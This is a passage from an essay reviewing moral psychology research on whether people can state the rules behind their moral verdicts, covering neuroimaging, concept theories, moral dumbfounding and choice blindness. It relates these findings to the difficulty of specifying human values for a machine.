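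Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, scanned 35 people while they read 48 dilemmas in which saving more lives meant harming someone. Only after reading each dilemma did participants learn which of three questions they had to answer: which option would have better results, which they would feel worse about, or which was more morally acceptable. People found the life-saving option more acceptable in dilemmas where other participants thought its results were especially good, and less acceptable where others felt worse about it. People therefore seem to combine both considerations into one overall verdict. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) was more active when they gave this verdict than when they answered either of the narrower questions. Montaser-Kouhsari, Woodward and colleagues give a similar account, in which separate regions represent the emotional and utilitarian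 assessments and the vmPFC combines them into an overall moral value.

Papers disagree on whether this is the same scale that people use for money. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review from October 2025, says that one general system encodes both moral and non-moral values. But Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, found signs of two systems. They asked 25 students to choose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay. The same students also decided whether to kill a coma patient by taking the patient's organs to save up to ten other people. In these choices, the patient's criminal record, which ranged from none to that of a serial killer, took the place of delay. Ugazio and colleagues fitted models of the same form to both sets of choices. The value of money correlated with activity in the vmPFC, but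 moral value correlated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is often active when people think about other people's minds. However, the tasks differed in more than morality, since only the moral task was medical and involved other people.

Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, avoided some of these differences by using the same pictures for two tasks. Participants saw two pictures and chose either the one that showed the worse moral violation or the one that covered more of the background. Both kinds of choice fitted one mathematical model, in which evidence builds up to a threshold, and does so faster the more the pictures differ in severity or coverage. People who gathered evidence efficiently in one task tended to do so in the other, with a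 correlation of 0.45. Judging which act is worse was a lot like judging which shape is bigger, as we would expect if severity feels like a single quantity. But participants had already rated the severity of every picture on a one-dimensional slider, so the similarity came partly from the experiment's design.

In the brain scans, however, no region responded significantly to the difficulty of both kinds of choice, and the vmPFC did not track the severity of the picture people chose. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 brain-imaging articles and found that the vmPFC was more involved when people judged cases without competing principles, such as a killing for money, than when they judged dilemmas. This fits poorly with the idea that the region mainly weighs considerations against each other, because dilemmas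 have more to weigh. But the comparison used a lenient statistical threshold, so this is weak evidence.

A more basic objection is that people may choose without computing any value. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), point out that a very thirsty person can pick an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. People can also compare options on one dimension and move to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. Such shortcuts can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score could produce that pattern, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Brain activity that rises with value may reflect attention or preparing to move.

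Hayden and Niv write about choices between goods, but their argument weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the brain computes a level of goodness. It is a weaker objection to the claim that verdicts feel simple, because a person who reached "this one is worse" through a series of comparisons would still experience one plain verdict. The dispute about a common currency matters even less, because a person could have separate scales for moral value and money and still feel each as a single quantity. The models of Ugazio and colleagues assume one value for each moral option, whichever brain region represents it. None of these experiments tested whether the brain signals are what people feel when an act strikes them as wrong.

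### Concepts without definitions

A person might also find no parts in "wrong" because her mind never stored a definition of it. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are made of, and the main theories make different predictions about what reflection should find.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the view that a complex concept has a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. If "wrong" were like "bachelor", we should be able to find its definition by reflecting enough, and then write it down for a machine. Philosophers have long failed to agree on a definition, which is evidence, though not decisive, that "wrong" doesn't have one.

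According to prototype theory, a concept is a list of typical features, some of which count for more than others, and a thing falls under the concept if it matches the list closely enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* gives flamingos and penguins as examples of birds that lack most of the typical bird features. If moral concepts work like this, a person who tries to define "wrong" will list typical features such as injury, deceit and unfairness. Her list will seem complete because it covers the cases that come to mind first. The simplest prototype is an additive rule with a cut-off. It could get every yes-or-no verdict in the toy example right, but it would misjudge how wrong some acts are, because consent changes the score only when there is an injury, and an additive rule gives consent the same weight in every case.

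According to exemplar theory, people judge a new case by comparing it with particular cases they remember, rather than by checking it against a list of features. Gilbert Harman and colleagues suggested that moral judgment works this way. If it does, someone who tried to state the rule behind her moral judgments would find no rule to state. A description of how she judges would have to include the cases she remembers and a measure of similarity, and the measure might be harder to specify. Euthanasia, for example, resembles murder in some ways and surgery in others, and deciding which resemblance matters more is itself a moral judgment.

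The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended atomism, the view that most everyday concepts have no internal structure. On his account, a concept refers to a property because the property reliably causes people to think the concept, regardless of the process in between. The concept "good" could then be as simple as it seemed to Moore, even if the process that connects it to good things is very complicated.

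McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, think even stored examples are too rigid for morality. They compare "morally wrong" to the category "things to pack into a suitcase", which people put together when they need it, and which frequent travellers put together faster. In their view, a child learns in some situation that hitting is wrong, and each time she later treats it as wrong, the habit gets stronger. Eventually the judgment becomes automatic and the category seems stable, but McHugh and colleagues call this stability an illusion.

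McHugh and colleagues support the role of context with an experiment by psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. People were quicker to confirm that basketballs float if they had just read about someone using a basketball when a boat sank than if they had read about a well-worn ball. Their knowledge of basketballs was the same, but the situation brought different parts of it to mind. Similarly, killing in a rage and killing in cold blood might bring different features of killing to mind. If McHugh and colleagues are right, the full table would be enormous, because each relevant feature of the situation doubles its size.

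McHugh and colleagues suggest that what we call values are generalisations from particular moral judgements. From "hitting people is wrong" and "kicking people is wrong", a person may conclude that hurting people is wrong and then, after considering animals, that inflicting harm is wrong. These generalisations look like rules, but on this account the person's verdicts still come from the habit of classifying particular cases. Someone who mistakes her generalisations for the rule behind her verdicts will therefore underestimate how complex that rule is.

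The account also predicts moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a judgment they cannot support with a reason. On this account, it happens because people rarely discuss taboo acts and so get little practice in explaining what is wrong with them. The account also makes new predictions, such as that treating a friend's theft leniently will gradually make people more lenient towards theft in general. Until someone tests these, the account is mostly a reinterpretation of earlier findings. It is also flexible enough to fit any particular result easily, because it allows almost anything about a situation to change a verdict.

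McHugh and colleagues also mention psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that the members of a category share a hidden essence that makes them what they are. Someone who thinks this way about wrongness will assume that all wrong acts have one thing in common, and may expect a description of it to be short. This would explain the mistaken belief more directly than the lack of a stored definition does. But people can believe in an essence without thinking they know what it is, just as they could believe that all gold had a common nature long before anyone knew about protons.

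### When a judgment comes easily

People may also judge how complicated something is by how hard it was to think about. Psychologists call the ease of a mental process its fluency, and it affects even judgments unrelated to effort. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, for example, found in 1999 that people were slightly more likely to believe a statement printed in an easy-to-read colour. Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied a similar signal, which they called the feeling of rightness. They had people give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then think again for as long as they wanted. The more right the first answer had felt, the less time people spent reconsidering it and the less often they changed it.

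This would explain why people don't look behind an easy moral verdict. It might also explain why they think there is little to find there, if they mistake ease for a sign of a short rule. Ease depends on how far apart the options are, not on the length of the rule. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people chose faster and more accurately when the two pictures were far apart in severity. In the toy example, surgery and assault are six points apart and accident and assault only two, so the first pair should be easier to compare even though the same rule produces all the scores.

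If fluency explains why people underestimate the complexity of morality, they should think it simpler when considering clear cases than hard ones. This seems plausible, since people who argue about euthanasia often say that ethics is complicated, while few say so about a universe full of tiny reward-collecting programs. Even a feeling can take time in a hard case. Shenhav and Greene's participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to decide which option felt worse, compared with 4.5 seconds for moral acceptability and 4.1 seconds for which option had better results. A good test would show some people clear cases and others dilemmas, then ask both groups how many pages it would take to write down their moral rules. Studies of truth and confidence are only indirect evidence, since their participants did not estimate the length of anything.

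### Skills that hide their steps

Practice is another reason a judgment may seem to have no steps. Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for skills such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face, and remarked that we can know more than we can tell. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman illustrate this with a baseball player running to catch a high ball. Physics students can say that the ball follows a parabola, which Hauser and colleagues call expressed knowledge. The player has operative knowledge, which gets her to the right spot in time although she cannot state the principles it relies on.

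In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought the reason was that evolution had refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless and people think them easy, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. If he was right, the effort a task takes can be a misleading guide to its complexity. Moral judgment is probably a mixture of old and new. Concern for an injured child is likely to have a long evolutionary history, while the idea that a patient must consent to surgery is recent, and doctors learn it as an explicit doctrine.

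The designers of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. They wanted to reproduce a specialist's judgment, for instance about which bacterium was causing an infection, in a program made of if-then rules, so they asked specialists for their rules. The specialists could often judge a case quickly but found it hard to say how. The rules they gave were incomplete, and they noticed the gaps only when the program got a case wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. This resembles the dialogue about worthwhile happiness, except that it really happened and that diagnosing an infection has nothing to do with goodness. People may therefore underestimate the complexity of their values for the same reason they underestimate the complexity of any skill they have mastered.

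If practice hides the steps, beginners should be more aware of them than experts are. A visitor to a country with elaborate rules of hospitality should find the rules complicated, while her hosts find them obvious. If Fine is right that some intuitions began as reasoning, one might recover the reasons by asking people who are still learning, or those who teach them. This would not work for steps that were never conscious, such as those people use to recognise a face.

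### An inborn moral grammar

Hauser and colleagues think that much of morality was never conscious. They develop the philosopher John Rawls's analogy between moral judgment and Noam Chomsky's theory of language, as John Mikhail had also done in detail. English speakers can say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this, and Hauser and colleagues say children never get it wrong. Chomsky's explanation is that children are born with principles that limit what a language can be like, and with options that the language around them settles.

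By analogy, all humans would have a moral faculty with its own principles. It would first analyse an act's causes and consequences, including who caused the harm and whether they meant to. This analysis fills a gap in Haidt's model, in which people see an event and then feel an emotion. Someone standing over a dead body may be a murderer or a doctor who came too late, and the observer's mind has to work out which before it can produce the appropriate emotion. In trolley experiments, people's verdicts often follow the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, although many of them cannot state it.

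If such a grammar exists, the same patterns should appear in every culture and early in childhood, and moralities should vary only within the limits it sets. This would count against complexity of value, because inborn principles would restrict what a morality can be like, and the hidden rule might therefore be fairly compact. People might then be right that the rule is short, even though they would be wrong to think they could state it.

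The case for inborn principles is weaker in morality than in language. It depends on children knowing more than they could have learned, but a child may well hear enough verdicts to learn a long rule, given the estimate of 131,400. Parents also often tell children why they shouldn't hit their sisters, whereas hardly any parent has explained when "is" can be shortened. McHugh and colleagues would attribute the same patterns to practice. Fiery Cushman, one of the three who developed the analogy, later worked with Joshua Greene on a different explanation, in which much of the complexity comes from parts of the mind that aren't specific to morality.

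### Short rules made of complicated words

Hidden steps alone do not explain why people would think the rule is short. If a person feels only a total, has no stored definition, or uses a practised skill or an inborn grammar, she lacks information about the rule's length and could as easily guess that it is long. Something else must lead her to guess that it is short. The ease of judging, a belief in essences, and handy generalisations might each have this effect.

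Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, suggest a further source of the belief, and perhaps a more direct one.

They ask us to suppose that intuitive judgment follows an extremely simple rule: an agent acts wrongly if she intentionally causes harm. The rule is short because "intentionally" and "causes" stand for judgments that people make automatically and cannot define.

The law shows how complex the concept of "cause" is. The simplest definition, under which Frank's shot caused Mary's death if she would have lived had he not fired, is too broad. Suppose Frank's shot won him a shooting competition. The loser, Bruce, could no longer afford to fly home for Thanksgiving, so he wasn't there to save his aunt Mary when she choked on a cranberry. Mary would have lived if Frank had not fired, yet nobody would say that he caused her death. Courts therefore use another notion, proximate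 cause, which depends among other things on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. It matches people's intuitions much better, but no one has managed to define it. Similarly, the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, has pages of fine print on murder, even though the word seems to mean just intentionally causing another person's death.

Cushman and Greene also describe experiments on cases with no moral content. If John rolls a ball at some pins and Jane merely lets a ball roll into them, people see John as more of a cause of the pins' falling than Jane, and are more likely to think he meant to knock them down. If the pins are replaced with a child, John seems to have acted worse than Jane. The moral distinction between doing and allowing could therefore come partly from how people think about causes in general. Some of this work was unpublished when they wrote, and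 their simple rule is a supposition. Even so, it shows how someone who correctly believes she has a short rule could still be wrong that she could easily specify it.

The toy rule has the same weakness. It fits on one line because it takes *C* as given, but deciding whether *C* is 1 can be very hard. A patient may have signed the form while drunk, at fifteen, or after a doctor played down the risks. When one person tells another not to hurt anyone on purpose, the listener fills in what counts as hurting and as "on purpose", so the speaker has no reason to notice that she left it out. How much a short rule leaves unsaid therefore depends on the listener. A machine that had already learned human notions of cause, intention and consent could do far more with the rule than one that needed each of them explained.

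## Experiments on whether people can state their moral principles

If people feel only the result of a moral computation, they should often be unable to state the principle behind it. This is hard to test because a researcher who asks people why an act is wrong cannot tell whether their answers are correct without already knowing which principle they followed.

For *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser wrote pairs of stories that differed in a single respect. If people reliably judge one story in a pair more harshly, that difference must be influencing them, whether or not they know it. The pairs tested three principles. According to the action principle, causing harm by acting is worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. According to the contact principle, harm is worse if the person causing it touches the victim. According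 to the intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a means to a goal is worse than causing equal harm as a foreseen side effect.

One pair of stories for the intention principle involved a runaway boxcar heading toward five people. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar. The man's body slows it down, and the five people survive. In the other, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track, away from the five people. The lever also drops a man off a footbridge onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him. Evan's plan works only if the boxcar hits the man, whereas Dennis's plan would work just as well if the man were somewhere else. On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory", people rated Dennis's action half a point more permissible on average.

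Evan's story also appeared in two other pairs. In one, which tests the action principle, Jeff does not pull a lever that would keep the man from falling. In the other, which tests the contact principle, Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his own hands. The study used 18 pairs, six for each principle, and 332 volunteers rated all the stories on a website. Their average ratings differed in the predicted direction in every pair, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

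The volunteers then saw up to five of the pairs again, with the two stories side by side and a reminder of which one they had judged more permissible, and explained why. They had to explain only verdicts that fitted the principle. A justification counted as "sufficient" if it mentioned a factual difference between the stories and presented it as the reason. The team accepted any difference that could account for the person's verdicts, but 95% of the sufficient answers relied on the principle that the pair was testing. The team discarded 65 answers that were nonsensical or based on a misunderstanding and classified the other 526, each of which could belong to more than one category.

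| What people wrote | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient justification | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| A principle that did not fit their own verdicts | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| That they were unsure how to justify the verdicts | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| That they now saw no moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| That they had made a slip, or had assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

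The same people did the same task for all three principles, often with the same story, so the low figure for intention cannot be explained by a general difficulty with explaining things. The differences also remained when Cushman and colleagues controlled for the difference in people's ratings of the two stories. How well people can state a moral principle therefore depends on the principle. The intention pairs are evidence against theories that all moral judgment is open to introspection, and the action pairs are evidence against theories that none of it is.

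The problem is greater for the first theory. People who had both stories in front of them could have worked out the action principle by comparing them, because one story said that somebody pulled a lever and the other said that somebody didn't. The 81% who stated it therefore knew the principle by the time they wrote, but they may not have used it consciously when they judged. The difference between a means and a side effect is harder to see in the stories, so some of the 68% who failed to state it may have had trouble comparing the stories rather than lacking insight into their own judgments.

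Most people could state the contact principle, but many did not endorse it. One person admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues think that such people judged by intuition, discovered the principle when they had to explain their judgments, and immediately rejected it. Anyone trying to specify these people's values would have to decide whether to include a principle that predicts their judgments but that they reject.

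Some of the excuses in the last row of the table were probably confabulated. People claimed to have clicked the wrong button, or to have assumed that nobody would be hurt when the story said that somebody would. Honest mistakes should have been equally common for every principle, as a share of all the pairs people judged, but people gave such excuses for 5% of the action pairs and 9% of both the contact pairs and the intention pairs. If 5% is the rate of genuine mistakes, people made up a little under half of their excuses for the contact and intention pairs because they couldn't explain their verdicts.

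### Double effect in a larger sample

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied the intention principle in about 5,000 visitors to the same website. They began with two famous cases. Denise, a passenger on an out-of-control train, can turn it away from five people and towards one. Frank can save five people by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into the path of a train. Most people (89%) said Denise's act was permissible, but only 11% said Frank's was.

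The researchers then looked at the explanations of 597 people who had approved of turning the train and condemned the push. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or relied on invented facts, such as that people walking on a railway line are reckless. Of the other 330 people, 30% gave a sufficient justification. The standard was lenient, since any factual difference between the cases counted, even an irrelevant one such as the sex of the person acting. The remaining 70% wrote things like "It was a gut feeling", or defended turning the train because five lives matter more than one and condemned the push because killing is wrong, although both reasons apply to both cases. Only 41% of the people who had read moral philosophy gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of the others.

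Denise and Frank differ in more than intention, because Frank touches his victim and puts him in new danger. Another pair of cases removes these differences. Ned and Oscar can each switch a train onto a loop of track that leads back to the five people. In Ned's case, a heavy man on the loop would stop the train. In Oscar's case, a heavy object would stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Among people who judged only one of these cases or judged it first, 72% approved of Oscar's act and 56% approved of Ned's.

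But only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one sitting judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote to people who had seen just one of the two and whose answer fitted the principle, and asked them to judge the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar's act but not Ned's. The two coders discarded 45 of these 68 people's explanations as blank or dependent on invented facts, and only three of the other 23 were sufficient.

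Three successes out of 23 is strikingly low, but the sample is small, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 34%. Some of the 68 may have changed their minds in the intervening five months, in which case they had no principle to report. Nearly everyone who saw the cases together treated them alike, so many people who are influenced by the distinction might reject it, as many did with physical contact.

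These experiments support one part of Yudkowsky's explanation, that people can be unaware of what produces their verdicts. They do not directly support the underestimation claim, because nobody asked the participants how easy they expected the explanation to be. A person who writes "I don't know how to explain it" may never have thought it would be easy. The experiments also do not show that the hidden principles are complex. The doctrine of double effect fits in one sentence, though "means" and "side effect" may be hard to define for a machine. A compact inborn moral grammar would therefore also explain why people fail to state the doctrine.

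### The brother and sister

Several years before these studies, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, asked people to defend their verdicts in conversation. Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France who decide it would be fun to make love. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015) describes the rest of the session. The students, from the University of Virginia, also considered an act of cannibalism and the Heinz dilemma, about a man who must steal to save his wife's life. The experimenter offered them juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach into it, and invited them to sign away their souls after death. The researchers expected students to reason about Heinz, but to reject the other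 acts and offers without being able to say why.

An interviewer played devil's advocate. When students mentioned inbreeding, he reminded them that the siblings had used contraception, and when they said the siblings would be hurt, he reminded them that no harm was done. At the start, 20% of students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the rest said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt told The Believer (2005) that some were puzzled and flustered, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded" and admitted with complete poise that they had no explanation. People in the second group may not have expected a moral verdict to come with an explanation, so not everyone who fails this test has necessarily discovered that they were wrong about themselves.

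Cushman and colleagues pointed out that the interviewer was asking people why their principle was right. Someone who says that brothers and sisters should not have sex has already stated a principle that fits their verdict perfectly. Most people can also say that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, but they might be just as speechless if asked why. This is a good objection to using dumbfounding as evidence that people do not know their own principles. But someone who wants to specify a value may still need the reason, because it helps to decide new cases. A person who cannot say why incest is wrong may not know whether the prohibition covers adopted siblings, or siblings who first meet at fifty.

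### Do dumbfounded people have reasons?

The harder objection is that the students did have reasons, but the interviewer talked them out of giving them. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret, with an average rating of 83. They were much less convinced that the siblings' relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). People who don't believe an act is harmless have an obvious reason to condemn it.

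Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students much as the original researchers had, but gave them a list of reasons to choose from. Of the 21 who condemned the act, none changed their verdict. On average, they each chose two reasons before the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, and 0.3 afterwards. Fifteen agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong, so they were dumbfounded by the original standard. Yet when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of the students who had contradicted themselves said they had felt under pressure or thought they had to answer as if the story were true.

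Students also dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address. Some had objected that the act *could* have hurt the siblings, which remains true even if it didn't, just as drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, whatever its results, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason. Six of the ten had at first said only something like "It's immoral", which the original researchers counted as a sign of dumbfounding. When the interviewer asked them to elaborate, all six explained that they meant incest is wrong in itself.

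Royzman and colleagues then tried to count the people who really had no reason for condemning the act. They surveyed 53 students, 68% of whom condemned it. In a later survey, they identified 14 students who believed that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned it. When an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, one changed her verdict, another gave up the view that harmless acts are never wrong, and a third said that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student in 53, or 1.9%. Royzman and colleagues note that this is not significantly different from zero, but a single genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding exists, so it is better to say that dumbfounding was rare in this group.

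The original study was still an unpublished report on about 30 students, and nobody had directly replicated it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and then turned them into a questionnaire. Participants read arguments against the usual objections, then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. In two samples, 20% and 16% chose the last answer, which counted as dumbfounded. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when the count included people who offered a reason but then wrote something like "it's just wrong".

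In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues answered Royzman by arguing that agreeing with a reason is poor evidence that one's judgment depended on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it's too much effort to change, dry off and wash. When John adds that the place will be crowded because of a surfing competition, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", though this reason played no part in the decision. Similarly, people who condemned Julie and Mark out of disgust might later agree that the relationship would suffer.

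In McHugh and colleagues' first study, 22 of the 110 participants chose "There is nothing wrong". Of those 22, 12 also endorsed one of the two reasons that Royzman and colleagues thought could explain condemnation, either that the act would do harm or that breaking a moral norm for fun is always wrong. If people can hold these beliefs without condemning the act, the beliefs may not be what leads others to condemn it. McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to explain their verdict in their own words right after giving it, and excluded someone from the count only if they both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in that explanation. The questions about harm came later, but people had already seen the statement about norms, which may have prompted some of them to mention norms.

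The second and third studies also included a test of consistency. People who condemn Julie and Mark because someone might get hurt should also object to other activities with that risk. The researchers asked participants about such activities in general, about boxing, and about contact sports such as rugby. In the second study, only one of 111 people applied the harm principle consistently to all three. The table gives the number of people who said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, followed by the number of people left in the count.

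| Whom the count leaves out | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a harm or norm reason | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Only those who endorsed a reason and had mentioned it themselves | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As in the row above, but harm counts as a reason only for those who apply it consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

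The percentages are hard to compare because the groups differ. As shares of all 502 people in the largest study, the four counts are 18%, 2%, 10% and 14%. Another 50 people said they had a reason but then gave only a bare declaration or a tautology, and counting them would raise the first figure to 27%. Excluding instead the 125 people who saw nothing wrong, and so had no condemnation to justify, would make the first figure 88 out of 377, or 23%.

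The test of consistency is too strict because it assumes that anyone who gives harm as a reason believes that every risk of harm is wrong. A person may object to risking a family relationship for one night's fun but not to risking a broken nose in a sport, because the harms and benefits differ. The test does show that "it might hurt someone" is at best part of the rule these people follow. If they think this phrase states their principle, they are leaving out the considerations that separate the siblings from the boxers, but nobody asked them whether they thought so.

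The interview does make people look more dumbfounded than they are, as Royzman and colleagues argued, but McHugh and colleagues were right that endorsing a reason afterwards doesn't make it the cause of the judgment. McHugh and colleagues also note that the interviews which reduced four dumbfounded students to one pressured the students to sound consistent, so those interviews are weak evidence that social pressure creates dumbfounding. The dispute leaves a plausible dumbfounding rate of roughly 2% to 27% for this story, well below the 68% who held on to their verdict in 2000. Most people who condemn the siblings can offer some support for their verdict, but that is far from a complete account of it.

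### Other countries and less unusual cases

Until recently, all this evidence came from Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to Chinese students, to Indian graduates, and to a mixed group recruited through a university in Dubai, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants in China and India judged four cases: the siblings, Heinz, a man pushed off a bridge to stop a trolley, and a researcher who takes home and eats part of a body her laboratory was going to throw away. For the mixed group, less offensive stories replaced incest and cannibalism. In one, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In the other, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week.

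In the Chinese group of 42, half gave the dumbfounded answer for at least one of the four cases, as did 49% of the 181 Indians and 39% of the 253 people in the mixed group. Rates for single cases were lower. For the sibling case, they were 17% in China and 18% in India, close to the Western figures. Another 123 Chinese students judged only the cannibalism story, and 38% of them said that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. These groups were educated, and two of them answered in English, so the results extend the finding to more countries but not to the general population of any of them.

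The pattern across cases fits poorly with the idea that people are dumbfounded by taboo acts because they rarely discuss them. In both the Indian and mixed groups, the rate of dumbfounding was highest for pushing the man off the bridge (26% and 19%). Even for Heinz, between 11% and 19% said that stealing the medicine was wrong but they could think of no reason. It is hard to believe that they could not think of "stealing is wrong". More likely, some people choose this answer when they have a reason but doubt it, perhaps because they have just read three arguments against it. McHugh and colleagues reject this explanation because choosing the answer means explicitly admitting to having no reason, and because it was the most conservative measure they had tried. In their earlier interviews, people who ended up dumbfounded had fallen silent for longer and made more attempts to find a reason, which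 suggests that admitting to having none is unpleasant.

Critics often object that runaway boxcars and incest scenarios written to be harmless reveal little about ordinary moral judgment, because people may have well-developed reasons for their views on lying or sharing but none for situations they will never meet. The broken promise is the closest these studies come to an everyday case. Only 9% of the mixed group gave the dumbfounded answer to it, mainly because most people saw nothing wrong with what the son did. Of the 66 people who condemned him, 22 (33%) could not think of a reason, compared with 28% of those who condemned the push from the bridge, 24% for eating the dog and 20% for Heinz. Sixty-six people are too few to show that everyday judgments are harder to justify than strange ones, but these results give no sign that they are easier.

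### Defending the opposite view

In most of these experiments, nobody could be sure whether the reasons people gave were the real ones. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to get explanations that could not be right. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes an early experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then handed them the picture and asked why they had chosen it. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People did not notice at the time in 87% of these cases, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

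Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". Of these, 81 rated general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare, and 79 rated statements on topical issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. The form was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a slip of paper stuck lightly to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, exposing versions of the same statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed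 to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenter then asked people to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. The trick had reversed two of the three. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each answer, for instance by saying "so you do agree that [statement]." People detected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Hardly anyone suspected a trick, and those who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. In total, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer.

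Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers read the transcripts, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters also guessed each person's position on the nine-point scale from the explanation alone. Their guesses correlated at 0.59 with the ratings for unaltered answers and at 0.71 with the false ratings for reversed answers. A listener therefore could not have used the fit between an explanation and a rating to tell whether the person had really given that rating.

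The people who missed reversals seem to have had opinions on these questions. Hall and colleagues left out everyone who had marked the middle of the scale, and the missed reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average. People with more extreme ratings detected more reversals, as one would expect if they cared more, but even at the ends of the scale they missed 31%. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people were better at catching reversals of topical issues than of abstract principles.

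If people gave these explanations as the reasons for their original ratings, they were confabulating, because a reason to permit surveillance cannot explain why someone wanted to forbid it. But the explanations could still be sincere and have some basis. A person who values both privacy and safety can give sincere reasons for either side, and the altered form may have reminded them of safety. Their values might then be just as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, and a single rating would record only how they balanced two of them at the time. A less charitable interpretation is that people barely held these values and made up a position to match the form. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

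The results also challenge the social intuitionist view that a quick feeling produces the verdict and reasoning merely defends it. As Hall and colleagues point out, if people had a gut feeling about surveillance, the opposite statement should have felt wrong when they read it aloud. This objection has less force against intuitions about particular acts. A sentence about government policy probably causes a weaker feeling than the thought of pushing a man off a bridge, and the participants in the park did not have to read out a statement approving of such an act.

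A later experiment found that people's confidence ratings can carry some information about their original opinion even when they don't notice that their answer has been switched. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements in Argentina, both in person and online. This did not change how people intended to vote, although it had done so in Sweden. People who missed the change defended views they had not expressed, but they were still less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones.

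## Tests of how well people know their own decision processes

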